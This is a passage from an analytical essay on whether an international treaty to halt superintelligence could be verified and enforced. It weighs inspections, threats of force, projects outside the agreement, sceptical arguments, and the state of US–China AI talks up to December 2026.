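On the other hand, AI researchers need chips and electricity for as long as they work. Replacing human researchers with AI would therefore move some of the research from places inspectors can't monitor into data centres, which they can inspect. This would help most if the systems needed a lot of computing to do useful research. It wouldn't help if a capable model ran on a few chips and its weights had already spread widely, a situation that Scher concedes would damage many plans.

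Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might make enforcement easier. If these systems gave some countries a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those countries could use them to enforce safety rules on everyone else. This might work, but the rest of the world would have to obey whoever had won the race, which a treaty is partly meant to prevent.

### Governments may refuse the inspections

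Even if all the technical problems had solutions, governments would still have to let foreigners into their laboratories. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether the US military might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its risks. Their consensus was that it wouldn't, since doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first.

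Scher believes that governments would probably accept even fairly invasive inspections if they agreed with MIRI about the risks, so he sees the obstacle as political will, not physical impossibility. He compares the effort to the way American society reorganised itself to fight the Second World War. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a similar case, arguing that inspectors who worked alongside staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make an unapproved training run about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller.

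That comparison fits a declared data centre with inspectors already inside, but not a building nobody has told them about. Scher's claim is also hard to test, because if governments refuse inspections, he can always reply that they aren't frightened enough yet. Better evidence against the claim would be a government that says superintelligence could kill everyone and still keeps inspectors out.

Persuading leaders might also backfire. A friend of Tomasik's worried that governments that heard about AI arms races would take the subject seriously and start racing earlier. Tomasik thought the risk was small, because films had already made the idea of very powerful AI familiar, and because governments that thought about it early would have more time to negotiate. But a leader could accept MIRI's claim that superintelligence would be immensely powerful and reject its claim that nobody could control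 it. In the earlier formula, that leader has a large G and an r close to zero.

### Force as the last sanction

Scher imagines members of the agreement giving an ultimatum to states that refuse. Those states would have to put their AI infrastructure under monitoring, or the members would do almost anything to stop them from building superintelligence, including destroying the infrastructure even if that risks retaliation. He calls the overall situation "verification at gunpoint", though he doesn't mean that inspectors would carry guns.

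Carrying out the threat would punish cheating, which raises L, and could physically stop a project before it succeeds, which prevents the cheat from collecting G. Only stopping the project is much use against a state that expects to be beyond punishment once it wins.

The obvious danger is war. Suppose a government will attack a suspected site if

q × H > W,

where q is the chance that its suspicion is correct, H is the harm it expects from the secret project, and W is the expected harm from the attack and any retaliation. If its leaders believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, they may judge H to be a hundred times as large as W. It would then make sense to them to attack on a suspicion of little more than 1%. The belief that makes the threat credible therefore also makes it more likely that they will bomb an innocent country. If they attacked ten sites with a 10% suspicion about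 each, they would on average be wrong about nine.

Scher writes that leaders wouldn't take such steps lightly, and the accused state would first have a chance to open the site. That is a safeguard if the state can prove its innocence, but inspectors in Iraq had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme when the invasion began in 2003. A state confident in its nuclear weapons might also refuse on principle and dare the others to attack. A threat of force is more believable against a small country with one large data centre than against the United States or China, which have the most advanced AI projects.

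### Projects outside the agreement

MIRI's researchers accept that a single reckless project outside the agreement could cause the catastrophe that everyone else had made sacrifices to avoid. Partial membership might even make matters worse at first, because the most careful countries would slow down while the least careful kept going. AI researchers might move to those less careful countries, and a member state could quietly run its own project there. If one country rushed to build superintelligence and the members doubted they could stop it, some might leave the agreement and join the race.

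The draft includes incentives to join and stay. Members could use the coalition's computing power for useful applications, and poorer members would get help paying for monitoring. Non-members would lose access to new chips and chip-making equipment, and might face import bans on their AI services. A member wanting to leave would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and the others could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence.

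MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology, though these examples aren't entirely reassuring. Other states repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea for twenty years, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it could not survive even one country building it.

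A reader of Scher's post raised the different case of a Latin American drug cartel. Cartels have money, are interested in unusual weapons and have survived decades of attempts to destroy them. The reader expected a ban to leave many unwanted chips for sale and many researchers willing to defect. Scher calls this a good point and a non-trivial problem. He replies that most chips would stay in legal use under monitoring, so there would be no glut, and that few people know how to build a leading model. He adds that social pressure and government action would discourage many of them from joining a cartel.

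Scher's reply seems right for now, because a cartel would need to buy, power and hide thousands of chips. The reply becomes less convincing as algorithms improve, because a group that needed only 100 chips and a stolen copy of an existing model would be a more realistic threat.

### Sceptics outside the rationalist community

Doubts about AI treaties are at least as common among people with no connection to rationalism. Tomasik cites the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argued in 2010 that an agreement on AI-driven weapons would face the same insurmountable obstacles as nuclear disarmament. One was that international institutions couldn't verify such an agreement.

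He also quotes a 1986 study in which Ted Greenwood concluded that no arms control agreement had ever stopped the United States from pursuing a new technology it wanted and could develop. Greenwood later judged the INF Treaty more significant, but it still banned only a particular use of technology that both sides already had. This is a serious problem for a treaty like MIRI's, which is meant to stop a technology before it exists. Inspectors at Votkinsk were able to check a factory gate, but they were looking for missiles that had been in service for years.

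Dodge and Hochberg go further and argue that the United States shouldn't try to make such a treaty. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They expect China to sign an AI treaty in order to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. Since China is behind in leading models and chips, slowing everyone else down would also help it catch up.

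Their main historical example is Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles. The other parties knew that Germany was rearming but lacked the will to act, so in the deterrence formula, p was close to 100% and L was close to zero. The example is therefore a better argument against weak enforcement than against inspections.

Dodge and Hochberg also claim that meaningful verification is almost impossible against a hostile regime. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing attack, and an inspector who counted the equipment would see no difference. This is a sound objection to a treaty that bans only harmful uses, but a much weaker objection to one that limits training. They don't discuss specific inspection methods in any detail, and they disclose in a closing note that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this claim.

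Their alternative is for the United States to deny China chips, cloud access and expertise while developing AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that Western control over key technologies will last five to ten years, and think good policies could make it last ten. But those policies would also require officials to track chips across borders, without any right to visit Chinese data centres. If officials can track chips well enough to hold China back, inspectors with access to the data centres should be able to track them at least as well.

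### What the US–China talks had produced by December 2026

Recent talks between the United States and China give some idea of how much verification the two governments might accept. Officials first discussed an AI dialogue when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

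The dialogue became official at a bad time. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models. China denied the accusation. Twelve days later, Bessent said the dialogue now existed and the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

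ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statement each government published after the leaders met again later that month. Both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for incidents, though the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Neither quoted passage mentions declarations, limits on training or inspections.

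In November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue at the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

In the clearest result from Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), it reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI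 under human control. TechRadar found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

| Subject | Position after the Shenzhen meeting |
|---|---|
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreed in September, with no public account of it in use |
| Sharing methods for testing models | An expectation that Bessent expressed |
| Human control of military AI | A spoken agreement, with no published text or means of checking |
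| General cooperation on AI | A pledge in the Chinese account of the meeting |
| Limits on training, declarations of chips, inspections | No announcement |

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi and Trump announced no major breakthrough. They met days after Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. The dispute matters for verification because a treaty like MIRI's would require the two countries to share information about the chips they are fighting over.

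Experts have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries could check each other's commitments. The researchers examine how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, and divide the methods for doing so into oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and call for more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. The paper shows that experts from both sides can work on the problem together, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

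American companies have meanwhile accepted some outside checking at home. In a meeting with White House officials, the companies that signed the September accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum standards for their technical controls by the end of January 2027, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. Their agreement is little evidence of whether they would admit inspectors sent by Beijing, since the accord is voluntary and the companies hire the auditors themselves.

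This shows that the two governments have started with the measures that require the least access. It doesn't prove that governments would refuse real inspections, because neither of these two appears to have asked for any. It also fits Scher's prediction that governments will accept inspections only once their leaders are afraid. Trump doesn't seem afraid. In Shenzhen he described superintelligence as "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and he has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of it.

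Some American politicians are more worried. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But a law binding only American companies would not address the West Point cadets' objection. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
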